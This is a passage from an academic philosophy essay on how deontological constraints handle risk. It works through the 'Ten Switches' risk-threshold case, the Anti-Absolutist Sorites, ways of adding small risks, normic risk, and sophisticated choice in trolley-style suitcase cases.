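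A case called the Buttons of Wrongness supports this reply. A mad ethicist lets the agent press only one of four buttons. The red button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut. The green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity. The yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. The agent presses one button but decides two moral questions. Tarsney tentatively suggests that choices correspond to degrees of freedom, meaning the facts that the agent can control independently. Whether the first skier dies is one such fact and whether the second dies is another, so there are two choices however many bullets the agent uses.

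The table below shows how this would apply to different versions of the panel in Ten Switches, keeping the 5% threshold. Turning on all ten circuits has a total risk of 18.3% in every row.

| Controls on the panel | Independent choices | Risk of each choice | May the agent turn on everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single switches | 10 | 2% | Yes |
| Ten single switches and a master switch | 10 | 2% | Yes, even with one pull |
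| Five switches, two circuits each | 5 | 3.96% | Yes |
| Two switches, five circuits each | 2 | 9.6% | No |
| Master switch only | 1 | 18.3% | No |

The second and last rows are the hardest to accept together. The agent may pull the master switch while the ten single switches are there, but not after someone removes them, even if the agent never intended to use them. Tarsney accepts the equivalent result for the skiers. If the only possible shot would hit both, the agent must let twenty people die, but the same shot is permissible if the agent could also have shot each skier separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

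Degrees of freedom can also be hard to count. A panel might have one switch for the first two circuits and another for the first four. The agent can then turn on none, two or four, but not the third and fourth alone. If this is one choice among three options, turning on all four has a 7.8% risk and is forbidden. If it is two choices, with the second pair available only alongside the first, each adds 3.96% and the agent may make both. Tarsney concedes having no worked-out way to decide what counts as one choice, and says the problem "may ultimately be fatal" to the proposal.

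### A thousand acts at 1%

Tarsney's main defence of this cost is that an absolutist has to pay at least as much somewhere. The defence takes the form of a sorites, an argument that moves by small and apparently harmless steps to a conclusion its target rejects. The Anti-Absolutist Sorites has eight premises:

1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain. Someone who denies this must either forbid almost everything or refuse to give uncertain agents any rule to follow.
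2. If so, a thousand people may each run such a risk, at different times and places and without coordinating, with different possible victims and different people to save. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to deny this step. It would mean that a permissible rescue could become wrong because of what 999 strangers were doing.
3. If so, one person may do the same thousand things over a lifetime, deliberating separately each time. To deny this is to give each person the lifetime risk budget that Tarsney finds implausible.
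4. If so, that person may do them all at once. (The agent is now an alien with a thousand fingers, each on its own button.) Anyone who stops here thinks that the time between the acts makes the moral difference.
5. If so, the agent may make the thousand choices with a single movement, using a master button that sits beside the others. The alternative is to hold that the number of movements matters.
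6. If so, the agent may press the master button when it is the only button. Denying this makes the verdict depend on the number of choices, although the movement and its possible effects have stayed the same.
7. If so, the agent may press it when the risks are no longer independent and exactly ten people are certain to die. Someone who disagrees must accept a 99.996% chance of killing at least one person, with ten deaths expected and up to a thousand possible, while rejecting ten certain deaths.
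8. If so, the agent may press it knowing the names of the ten. On the opposite view, killing some people to save many is permissible only for an agent who avoids finding out who they are.

It follows that an agent may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, so absolutism is false. A moderate deontologist can readily accept this, since saving a thousand people for each person killed may well override the constraint.

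For an absolutist, premises three to six list possible units to which the threshold could apply: everything one agent does, everything the agent does at one time, a single movement and a single choice. Someone who applied the threshold to Davidson's bodily movements would reject the fifth premise. Tarsney rejects the sixth, as Minimalism requires, judging it the least implausible place to stop.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose that a constraint should limit the risk to each individual. This proposal seems to get furthest through the argument before it must reject a premise. When exactly ten of the thousand people will die but nobody knows which, each still faces only a 1% risk. That changes when the agent learns the names, so the proposal must reject the last premise. This looks worse than rejecting the sixth, because the agent could then keep a permission to kill by refusing to read a list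 of the names.

### Risk as a difference in kind

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists get into this difficulty by borrowing what he calls the multiplicative model, which treats a risky act as a discounted version of the same act done with certainty. He thinks they should instead say that someone who acts under risk is performing a different act from someone who acts with certainty.

Suppose I promised my spouse I would buy something but have forgotten what. Yogurt seems most likely, so I buy yogurt. On Tenenbaum's view, I am trying to avoid breaking my promise, which is different from intentionally keeping it, because I don't know what would keep it. Similarly, killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are three different kinds of act. A deontologist might forbid killing, allow endangering people only for a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for small goods.

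The probability of harm alone does not determine what kind of act something is. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to cause someone's death by driving them somewhere than by firing a few bullets at them from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering them. The boundaries between kinds are also vague. If shooting at an attacker would seriously endanger a passing runner, aiming a millimetre further from the runner does not make the shot permissible. This view is an attractive alternative to a rule on which one percentage point of risk can determine whether an act is permissible, although Tenenbaum grants that someone must still explain why a long series of such tiny changes eventually makes the shot permissible.

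Small risks still add up when we consider what a person knows instead of using numbers. A soldier may know, at each shot, that the target is an aggressor and not an innocent civilian. But if the war goes on long enough, the soldier will not know that *every* target was an aggressor. It would be absurd if joining the war were permissible only for people who never thought about it as a whole.

Tenenbaum's solution is that a series of acts, or a policy of performing them, can itself be an act with its own moral status. Suppose an office worker brings a dog to work. One unidentified colleague has a severe allergy, but would react only if trapped with the dog in a broken lift. The risk is trivial. Then the worker becomes the lift operator and spends all day riding up and down with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is now wrong. If the colleague had fallen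 ill on one of the worker's earlier, occasional rides, the worker could have called it a tragic coincidence, but the lift operator can't say this because a reaction was likely sooner or later. The operator could still bring the dog in occasionally without doing wrong.

Tenenbaum therefore accepts the result that Jackson and Smith treat as an objection, that a series of acts can be wrong even though every act in it is permissible. This violates agglomeration. The same is true of prudence. It can be sensible to cycle to one concert through dangerous traffic but foolish to commute that way for ten years, even though no single ride is a mistake.

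It is less clear when a series of acts should get the same verdict as a single act with the same total risk. Tenenbaum thinks it should when someone fires six guns at Mary, or drives to a shop knowing that the car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. The trip is wrong even though each individual's risk is about one in seven billion. A criminal justice system will also almost certainly punish some innocent people over time, but Tenenbaum does not think this makes it wrong to have one. Setting up such a system is an essentially different act from holding a trial. The closest thing to a test is whether the larger act has a purpose beyond those of its parts, as declaring war has a purpose beyond winning any particular battle.

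By that test, pulling all ten switches looks more like firing the guns than like founding a court, because its only purpose is the ten rescues. An agent who knows that all ten are coming cannot refuse to consider them together. Pulling them all might still be permissible, because a rule that allows endangering people for a very significant good might allow it for the sake of 180 lives.

If the whole series is wrong, the agent still needs to know where to stop. Tenenbaum allows that the wrongness of a series sometimes "trickles down" to its members when they would be pointless alone. Shooting at the enemy only now and then is little reason to go to war, so if the whole war is wrong, each part of it may be too. But each pull saves its own group of people whatever the agent does about the other switches. So on this view, an agent at the third switch can know that pulling too many would be wrong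 and that pulling this one is permissible, and so can an agent who has already pulled nine.

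## How should small risks be added together?

Whether the agent may pull the third switch depends on which risks count towards the 5%. We might count the risks to each bystander separately, all the risks that one agent takes, or the risks that everyone takes. It might also be a mistake to add risks at all.

### A separate total for each victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch would apply the threshold to the risk that each individual faces. This permits all ten pulls if each one endangers a different bystander, but only two if they all endanger the same person. With five bystanders, all ten pulls are permissible if each person faces only two, a combined risk of 3.96%.

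The proposal helps explain how it can be permissible to have criminal courts. As Huemer notes, a court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but it is unlikely to do this to any given person.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that the proposal needs several further commitments. It has to deny that groups have rights, because a right held by all ten bystanders together would face the combined risk of 18.3%. It also has to specify whether the agent owes the duty to each particular person (a duty *de re*) or to whoever would come to harm (a duty *de dicto*). Only the first reading permits pulling all ten switches, because on the second, doing so has an 18.3% chance of killing the person to whom the agent owes the duty.

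Duties to particular people have problems of their own. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that also affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people the policy harms would not have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the government has wronged any of them (the non-identity problem). We would also need a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. On one theory, people survive only as long as they can remember their earlier experiences. Risks spread over enough years would then fall on different people and never add up, even if they all threatened the same body. Lee-Stronach compares this search for further commitments to "Whack-A-Mole".

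In one of Lee-Stronach's cases, adapted from Jackson and Smith, a patient has three life-threatening conditions. Each needs a different drug, and each drug has a small chance of harming the patient. If that chance is 2% per drug and the threshold is 5%, the doctor may give any two of the drugs but not all three. The case closely resembles the one-bystander version of Ten Switches, but an individualist has a better answer to it. The patient bears the risks but also gets the benefits, so they have no reason to object to the third drug, whereas the lone bystander gets nothing from the rescues. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch base constraints on what each person is entitled to object to, so they can treat the two cases differently.

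Huemer's case of War Options is much more damaging. Joe is a soldier in a just war and has three possible tactics, any of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it cost. Killing non-combatants violates their rights, while killing enemy combatants does not. Suppose Joe must not impose a risk above 10% on any innocent person:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Within the limit? |
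|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is probably a combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
| Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are probably all combatants but may all be innocent | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

If Joe can only shoot the brother or destroy a city, the rule requires him to destroy a city. Lowering the limit to 5% does not help, because Joe could choose at random from twenty cities instead of ten. With enough cities, the risk to each inhabitant becomes as small as we like, although a million people are still certain to die.

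An individualist could add a second limit, on the chance that *anyone* is killed. In a note to *Anton's Game*, Lazar considers a similar move from each person's chance of suffering a harm to the chance that someone will suffer it. The second limit would rule out destroying a city. But if it were also 5%, it would forbid pulling all ten switches while permitting each pull, which is the conflict the individualist set out to avoid.

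### Eliminate, then decide

Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) gives another defence of the threshold, which does not depend on whose risk it is. As Lee-Stronach describes it, the agent first eliminates every option whose chance of breaking a constraint exceeds the threshold, then chooses among the rest, perhaps by maximising expected utility (the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

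If the agent had to set all ten switches at once, this rule would work well. It would eliminate every combination with three or more pulls and then select the fourth and seventh switches. The agent would never have a duty to pull all ten, because that option would be eliminated before the agent weighed benefits.

Lee-Stronach objects that the first step can eliminate every option. Suppose a doctor must treat thirty patients, each of whom is 90% likely to respond to drug A and 10% likely to respond to drug B, and the wrong drug harms the patient. Even if the threshold is a very lenient 95% chance of harming someone, the doctor may not give everyone drug A, because the chance that it harms at least one patient is about 96%. Giving everyone drug B is even more likely to harm someone. Giving drug B to only some patients would break another absolute duty, which is never to use a drug that is more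 likely than the alternative to harm the patient. No option remains, although a doctor who cared about each patient would give them all drug A.

We could repair the rule by telling the agent to take the least risky option when none survives. That would give every patient drug A. Ten Switches doesn't need this repair, because leaving the switches alone is always safe. But the switches come one after another. At the third switch, pulling survives the first step if we consider only that switch, but not if we include the two earlier pulls. Hawley's rule works on a list of options, and we still have to decide what goes into the list.

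### A running total for each agent

The obvious way to include the earlier pulls is to keep a running total, as some planning software for machines does. A new act is then permissible only if the total, with this act included, stays within the threshold. If the agent's total so far is *R*, the next act may carry a risk of at most:

1 − (1 − *t*) / (1 − *R*)

In Ten Switches, the first two pulls bring the total risk to 3.96%. A third would be permissible only if its risk were no more than 1.08%, so the agent stops. The running total now keeps the series as a whole within the threshold, but it doesn't determine which risks are worth taking, and the agent has too little of the allowed risk left to pull either of the switches that would save fifty people.

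This approach fits a common view of constraints, on which each of us has a special responsibility for our own wrongdoing. If I must not kill, it seems natural to ask how likely it is that *I* will have killed someone by the end. But an agent who has used up the risk budget can take no further risks. Suppose the budget is 5% over a lifetime, and someone takes three risks a day, each with a one in a million chance of killing another person. After about 47 years, this person may no longer make toast or drive a dying neighbour to hospital.

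Huemer tests the running total on criminal trials. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is no more than a thousandth of the threshold, which is 0.005% if the threshold is 5%. If every conviction carried that risk, a million convictions would punish about 50 innocent people. A state that kept a running total would have to stop convicting after 1,025 convictions. To fit a million convictions within the threshold, it could convict only when the chance of innocence was about one in twenty million or less.

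We could keep the courts open by adding up the risks separately for each juror, but this would make the standard of proof depend on who was on the jury. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict if it is 95% sure of the defendant's guilt. Another has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent, so it has to be about 99% sure this time. Members of the same jury could also need different levels of proof, depending on their previous trials. Defence lawyers would have a reason to choose jurors who had often voted to convict. This is a serious objection because a high standard of proof is supposed to protect the defendant, who needs the same protection whatever the jurors have done in the past.

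Someone who likes running totals could restrict them to shorter series. Keeping one total for ten switches that the agent knows are coming is less strange than keeping one for every risk in a lifetime. But then we need to know where a series begins and ends, which is as hard as counting acts. If an agent at the third switch could count the first two pulls as a separate series, the agent would be allowed another 5% of risk.

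### Do harmless risks still count?

Suppose a screen beside the switches shows after each pull whether the bystander survived, and the first two pulls killed no one. Should the agent still count the 3.96% risk?

How small risks should be added together depends on what the total is supposed to measure. It might measure the probability, given the agent's present evidence, that the series will have killed someone by the end. Learning that no one had died so far would then reset the total to zero. An agent who kept learning this could pull all ten switches, even though the chance of killing someone was 18.3% at the start, including for an agent who planned to stop at the first death. Learning that someone had died would raise the total to 100%, and the agent could then take no further risk, even one in a billion.

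Alternatively, the total might count each risk as it stood when the agent took it, but this also seems wrong. Learning that a pull was harmless would not lower the total, so the agent would have to stop after two harmless pulls. The total also would not rise if the agent learned that the first pull had killed someone. It would still be only 2%, so the agent could go on to pull the second switch.

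Lazar's *Anton's Game* raises the same question about harm that has already happened. Anton, who takes his name from the killer in Cormac McCarthy's novel *No Country for Old Men*, will kill his captives unless the agent flips a coin. If it lands heads, the captives go free. If it lands tails, Anton kills somebody else and offers the agent another flip. Suppose there are five captives and the agent always flips. The expected number of other people who die is

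1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

although there is no limit to how many might actually die.

Flipping looks like a reasonable gamble at the start, since one expected death is fewer than five. The difficulty comes after the first tails, when someone has died and the captives are no safer. The philosophers Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf, writing about when to end a war, defend a fixed limit on acceptable harm. One death reaches that limit here, so the agent must not flip again. Lazar calls this "surely too severe". The philosopher Jeff McMahan generally prefers to ignore past harms, but then the agent may keep flipping however many people have died.

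Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* develops a view between these two. A trolley is heading towards five people. Pulling a lever might send it down a track where it stops harmlessly, or round a loop where it kills one person and comes back towards the five. Someone new then takes the victim's place on the loop, and the agent faces the same choice again. Lazar assumes that saving five people is worth at most one expected death, and compares three views of what the agent may do after the first death:

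- **The Quota View.** The agent has used up the budget and must stop. This holds even if the next pull has only a one in a thousand chance of killing anyone, or would at worst cost someone a finger.
- **The Prospective View.** The past is irrelevant. If the first pull was permissible, so is every later pull at the same odds, without end.
- **The Discount View.** Past deaths weaken the case for another pull, but never remove it. The agent may always take a small enough risk to save the five.

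Moellendorf suggests that the Quota View could allow for a lost finger by raising the original budget slightly. Lazar replies that we could say the same about the next finger, and the one after that.

The Discount View distinguishes two kinds of reason to save the five. Their lives would be just as good to live after ten failed attempts as after none, so the reason to protect their well-being stays just as strong. But they also have a *claim* to help, which the agent could wrong them by ignoring, and Lazar thinks this claim weakens as attempts fail. The agent has already shown the five respect by taking serious moral risks for them, and they have already had a fair chance of survival. After five deaths on the loop, other people have given up as much for them as they could ever give in return. And if the beneficiaries of a rescue owe compensation to those it harms, the five come to owe compensation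 they can never provide.

This is a more attractive account of past harm than a fixed budget, but it does not support a running total in Ten Switches. Lazar holds that if five different people were on the track the second time, their claims would be undiminished, because nobody would have made sacrifices for them yet. Each switch in Ten Switches saves a different group, so even if the first pull killed someone, the people the second would save have as strong a claim to help as before.

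Lazar also imagines that the same person is on the loop every time and suffers severe but temporary pain. At some point the agent clearly has to stop. Lazar takes this as evidence that total harm matters even when it falls on many people. An individualist could agree that the agent has to stop, but conclude only that there is a limit to what we may impose on any one person.

As for harmless risks, we can extend Lazar's case by supposing that the trolley sometimes goes round the loop without hitting anyone. The five have still had a chance of survival, and the agent has still taken a moral risk for them, so their claim might weaken a little. But they owe nobody compensation, and nobody has made a sacrifice that they need to match. A harmless risk should therefore count for less than a death, and only against the people for whom the agent took it. (An absolutist cannot simply adopt this account,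 because Lazar is weighing costs against benefits throughout.)

### Adding everyone's risks

Suppose ten strangers each control one of the ten switches. If we add their risks together, the first two are permitted to pull theirs but the third is not, even though the third has never endangered anyone and may not know about the other two.

Huemer points out that on this approach one person's act could become wrong because of a risk someone else took yesterday. A jury would have to consider the chance that every other jury had convicted an innocent person, and the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as the number of trials grew. The same problem arises for driving. Suppose 50,000 people in a town each make one trip a day, with each trip having a one in a million chance of killing someone. Their combined risk would reach the 5% threshold on the second day, after 51,293 trips. After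 that nobody could permissibly drive, not even an ambulance driver, because no benefit can justify an act above the threshold.

If we add together the risks that different people take, starting the count today would be arbitrary. But if we include everything that people have done in the past, the total is already 100%, because some of them have certainly killed innocent people. Then either nobody may take any further risk, which is a rule nobody could live by, or the threshold can no longer forbid anything, because no act can raise the total, and we have abandoned the constraint. This supports a claim that Tarsney, in the Anti-Absolutist Sorites, finds undeniable, that a thousand strangers may each take a risk that any one of them could take alone.

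We could combine this approach with the individualist one by adding up the risks that everybody imposes on each potential victim. This only delays the problem. Suppose a thousand cars a week pass a particular house, and each has a one in ten million chance of killing the person who lives there. After a little under ten years the total reaches 5%, and no one is allowed to drive past again.

Ignoring other agents completely would also be a mistake. Ten friends could get around a limit on each agent's total risk by taking one switch each. McKerlie's "conspiracies" are cases of this sort. It seems reasonable to add the friends' risks together but not the strangers', because only the friends are carrying out a shared plan. But adding risks by plan means judging whole plans again instead of single acts.

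### Risks that do not add up

The approaches so far disagree about which probabilities to combine. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, suggests that we use *normic* risk instead of probability to decide which risks we may ignore. Normic risk depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need.

Suppose a sober, alert driver makes a short trip to the pharmacy in a car that has just been serviced. A fatal accident would be improbable, and it would also need an explanation, such as someone having tampered with the brakes or the driver suddenly losing consciousness. The normic risk of an accident is therefore low. If the driver were drunk, an accident would need less explanation, so the normic risk would be higher.

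Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality. The most normal outcomes have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on, so a *higher* degree means a *lower* risk. The agent may ignore any outcome whose degree is above a chosen threshold, and then uses ordinary probabilities to evaluate the outcomes that remain. The important rule concerns the possibility that at least one of two things happens:

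abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y

The reasoning is that "X or Y" is true only if X is true or Y is true, so we can explain it by explaining whichever needs less explanation. If each of the ten deaths in Ten Switches would have degree 2, so does the possibility of at least one death. An agent who may ignore everything above degree 1 may therefore ignore both each individual death and the possibility of at least one. This holds for any number of switches, as long as one pull does not make a death from another less surprising. The verdicts on single acts and on the whole plan can then no longer conflict, and the agent does not need to keep a running total of the risks.

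On the normic account of risk, an agent also cannot make a large risk disappear by dividing it up. Smith imagines someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of catching a disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second is only about 0.02%. If the visitor may ignore a probability that small, they may ignore every second of the visit, and therefore the whole risk. But catching the disease in the first second would need no more explanation than catching it at some point during the hour. The normic risk of catching it in that second is just as high, so the visitor is not allowed to ignore it.

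How this applies to Ten Switches depends on how the switches work. If each contains a random device that kills the bystander in two cases out of a hundred, a death would need no special explanation, so the agent could not ignore the risk even at the first switch. An absolutist who ranks the constraint above saving lives would then have to leave all ten alone. If each switch instead has a safety guard that fails in two cases out of a hundred, always because of some unusual fault, a death would need a special explanation, so the agent might be allowed to ignore the risk and pull all ten.

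The first verdict is very strict. In another of Smith's cases, someone can relieve a friend's headache with a pill from a large pile, but at least one pill is poisonous. If they pick at random, picking a poisonous pill needs no more explanation than picking any other. Smith accepts that the risk is therefore never negligible, even at one in a billion, which brings back the any-risk rule for anything that works like a lottery.

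The second verdict is too lenient, and it gets worse as the series grows. If an agent pulled two hundred switches with safety guards, the chance of killing at least one person would be about 98%, yet the normic risk would be the same as for a single pull. Smith's rule correctly implies that each failure would need its own explanation. But if a guard fails two times in a hundred, at least one failure in two hundred pulls needs no special explanation, and it would be much stranger if there were none.

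Smith acknowledges that a highly probable outcome can count as negligible, calls this "troubling" and leaves a full treatment for later. One partial reply is that the threshold can become stricter when the stakes are high. But if it became stricter simply because the series was longer, we would be adding up the risks after all. The other partial reply is that the agent may ignore a negligible risk but doesn't have to. This is little help to someone who believes in a constraint, because a constraint is supposed to forbid certain acts whether or not the agent chooses to worry about them.

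Normic risk does better with criminal trials, at least at first. If the evidence against each defendant is strong, a wrongful conviction would need an explanation, perhaps a lying witness or a contaminated sample. A court could then ignore that possibility in every trial, and every juror could use the same standard of proof. But suppose a legislature is deciding whether to pay for an appeals court that would free the 50 innocent people among a million convicts. If it may ignore the possibility of a wrongful conviction in each case, then by Smith's rule it may also ignore the possibility that any of the million were wrongly convicted.

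## Does looking ahead solve the problem?

The agent who plans at every switch to pull that one and the next, and then stop, never asks whether they will stop. If they did ask, they would see at the first switch that they will change their mind at the second. In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts their later choices, treats them as fixed, and picks the best present step given them.

### Planning around a later self

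The idea comes from the economics of saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to more distant dates. Suppose this person gives next year half the weight of the present year, and the year after that two-fifths. In 1956, they count 1957 as 1.25 times as important as 1958. When 1957 arrives, it has full weight and 1958 has half, so they count 1957 as twice as important. They will consume more in 1957 than they had planned, although nothing has surprised them. Strotz showed that such a person will keep to their plans only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion each year, so that a date *t* years away has weight *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*.

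People whose weights do not follow this pattern can respond in two ways. They can precommit, which means removing their later options or attaching a penalty to them. For example, Strotz chose to receive an academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he lost some interest. If precommitment isn't possible, they can choose the best plan among those they would carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and later economists, including Peter Hammond in 1976, called it sophisticated choice.

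The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The candidate has an offer of the full professorship. For $20 each time, a corrupt dean will exchange it for the assistant post, then that for the associate post, and then that for the full professorship again. Like Alex with the computers, a candidate who accepts each exchange without considering later ones pays to end up where they started, and in this case loses $60.

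Suppose the candidate knows all three offers in advance. They can see that they would accept the third exchange. Accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 poorer. They like that less than keeping the assistant post, so they would refuse the second. Accepting the first would therefore get them the assistant post for $20. They prefer this to what they have now, so they pay once and stop.

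But a cleverer dean can exploit a candidate who looks ahead. The dean first offers to confirm the full professorship for a fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and then, if they refuse again, the assistant post. A candidate who turns down all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying. Working backwards, the candidate sees that they would take the assistant post at the end, and so would take the associate post before it. They prefer the full professorship with the fee to the associate post, so they pay to stop themselves from taking the associate post later.

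### Ten Switches from the last switch back

Suppose the agent in Ten Switches looks ahead and applies the 5% threshold to all the risk that still lies in front of them, including the risk from pulls they expect to make later. Earlier pulls don't count, as separability requires. We also assume that the agent wants to save people and will pull a switch whenever the rule permits it. The reasoning starts at the tenth switch:

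| Switch | Later pulls the agent expects | Risk ahead if they pull this one | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 2% | Pull |
| 9 | The tenth | 3.96% | Pull |
| 8 | The ninth and tenth | 5.88% | Leave |
| 7 (saves fifty) | The ninth and tenth | 5.88% | Leave |
| 5 and 6 | The ninth and tenth | 5.88% | Leave |
| 4 (saves fifty) | The ninth and tenth | 5.88% | Leave |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The ninth and tenth | 5.88% | Leave |

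The agent leaves the first eight switches alone and pulls the last two. This keeps the risk of the whole series within the threshold, which the myopic agent failed to do. But the agent saves only twenty people at a risk of 3.96%, when pulling the fourth and seventh switches would have saved a hundred at the same risk.

Who survives depends on the order of the switches. If the two that save fifty people came last, the agent would pull both. In any earlier position, the agent has to leave them, and would have to leave the fourth switch even if it saved five thousand people. Someone could therefore make the agent do less good by adding another switch at the end. Suppose an eleventh switch saves one person at a 4% risk, and the rule permits pulling it because the benefit is large enough. The agent will pull it, so also pulling the tenth switch, or any earlier one, would bring the risk ahead to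 5.92%, which is more than the rule permits. Adding the eleventh switch reduces the number of people the agent saves from twenty to one.

The results are even stranger over a lifetime. A running total forbids everyday risks late in life, once the agent has used up the budget, while looking ahead forbids them early in life. Suppose a twenty-year-old expects to live to eighty and would like to take three risks a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. They would have to avoid all such risks until about the age of thirty-three, and could then take three a day until they die. People also rarely know which drive will be their last, so they don't know where to start reasoning backward.

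The table also depends on counting the agent's later pulls as part of the present option. The agent could instead treat those pulls as background facts, as they would treat the pulls of ten strangers. Each pull would then add no more than 2%, the rule would permit all ten, and looking ahead would make no difference. So sophisticated choice restrains the agent only if they already accept that some of the risk beyond the present act counts against that act.

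The reasoning has another gap. To judge the fourth switch, the agent has to predict what they would do after pulling it. According to the table, pulling it is wrong, so they have to predict how they would act after breaking the rule. They might be too shaken to touch another switch, in which case the risk ahead was only 2% and pulling the fourth switch was permissible after all. Gustafsson raises the same problem for money pumps, and finds it implausible that agents must go on trusting their own rationality after they have acted irrationally. The problem disappears when the choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence, as paying the cleverer dean does, but it remains in Ten Switches because leaving a switch alone just brings the agent to the next one.

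Strotz's other strategy would work better here. If the agent could lock the fifth, sixth, eighth, ninth and tenth switches before starting, they would expect to pull only the seventh after the fourth. They could then pull both and save a hundred people. But a moral rule seems less plausible if the agent has to disable five ways of saving lives to follow it well.

### Three people in suitcases

Looking ahead can also go wrong when there is only one risky act, if the agent is about to learn something. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) uses two versions of a trolley case to show this. Three people, A, B and C, are each trapped in a suitcase. Two suitcases lie on a track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. The agent can push a lever that topples the third suitcase onto the track, killing the person inside but stopping the trolley before it reaches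 the other two.

In Opaque Footbridge, someone has just shuffled the suitcases and nobody knows who is where. Each person has a one in three chance of dying if the agent pushes and a two in three chance otherwise. Assuming that dying as a trolley stop is no worse for someone than dying under the trolley, pushing is in everyone's interest. In Transparent Footbridge, everyone knows who is in which suitcase. If A is on the footbridge, pushing will certainly kill A, who would otherwise certainly live.

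Kowalczyk sets out three main views. Permissivism has no constraints and implies that the agent should push in both cases. Ex-post deontology prohibits doing or intending harm even when the harmful act is in everyone's interest beforehand, so it rules out pushing in both. Under ex-ante deontology, which lies between them, the agent should choose an option that gives everyone a better prospect than any other, even if it involves a kind of harm that would otherwise be wrong. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Kieran Setiya have each defended a different compromise, in which the agent is free to choose whether to push in one of the two cases.

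| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare's view | Push | Either |
| Setiya's view | Either | Don't push |

Ex-ante deontology has considerable appeal. Nozick defended constraints partly on the ground that a person we sacrifice gets nothing that makes up for the loss. In Opaque Footbridge, everyone gets a better chance of survival in advance, so this reason for the constraint no longer seems to apply. The view also has much in common with the individualist reply to Jackson and Smith, since both depend on what each person could object to before anyone knows who will be harmed.

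A limit on the chance of killing *anyone* doesn't distinguish the two cases, because pushing is certain to kill somebody in both. A limit on the risk to each person might distinguish them. A 40% limit, for example, would allow the push while the suitcases were closed and forbid it once they were open.

### Starting to push, then stopping

Case One adds a second decision to Opaque Footbridge. At 12:00, the agent can walk away or start pushing the lever. The lever is rusty, so it will work only if the agent starts then and keeps pushing until the trolley reaches the footbridge at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have peeked out of their suitcases. If the agent stops at that point, the person on the footbridge will realise how close they came to a terrible death and be mildly traumatised.

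In Case Two, the lever works smoothly, but the agent has to stay until 13:00. They can push at 12:00, or wait until everyone knows who is where and decide then. Pushing early will mildly traumatise the two survivors on the track, who will have to listen to an extra hour of screaming from the person who fell.

From the point of view of 12:00, each person's chances are as follows:

| Course of action | Death | Survival with mild trauma | Unharmed survival |
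|---|---|---|---|
| **Case One** | | | |
| Push and keep pushing | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Push, then stop at 13:00 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Walk away at 12:00 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Case Two** | | | |
| Push at 12:00 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wait, then push at 13:00 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Wait, then don't push | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose an ex-ante deontologist in Case One chooses myopically. At 12:00, pushing and continuing to push is best for everyone, so the agent begins. At 13:00 the agent learns that A, say, is on the footbridge. Continuing is now against A's interest, so the constraint applies again and the agent stops. The two people on the track die, as they would have if the agent had walked away, and A is traumatised for nothing.

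This violates a principle Kowalczyk calls Sequential Pareto, which says that an agent may not follow a course of action that is certain to have the same outcome as another available one, except that someone is worse off. A deontologist has no obvious reason to reject the principle here, since stopping at 13:00 and walking away at 12:00 both let the trolley continue without using anyone to stop it. The violation is especially awkward for an ex-ante deontologist, whose view was supposed to respect everyone's interests.

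The compromise views still allow an agent to traumatise someone pointlessly without doing wrong at any single step. On Hare's view, the agent should start pushing and may stop, while on Setiya's view, they may start and must stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem using the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to rank. Abraham may then set out for the mountain to sacrifice his son, and may also turn back when he gets there. But turning back at the mountain is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

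Looking ahead solves Case One for the ex-ante deontologist. They know at 12:00 that they would stop at 13:00, so pushing gives everyone a two in three chance of death and a one in three chance of trauma. Walking away leaves everyone with the same chance of death and no trauma, so they walk away.

### Acting before the suitcases open

In Case Two, the same foresight leads the agent to do harm. They know that if they wait until 13:00, they will see who is on the footbridge and refuse to push. Waiting therefore gives everyone a two in three chance of death. Pushing at 12:00 reduces this to one in three but causes the survivors mild trauma. If the trauma is mild enough, pushing at 12:00 is in everyone's interest, so a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist pushes.

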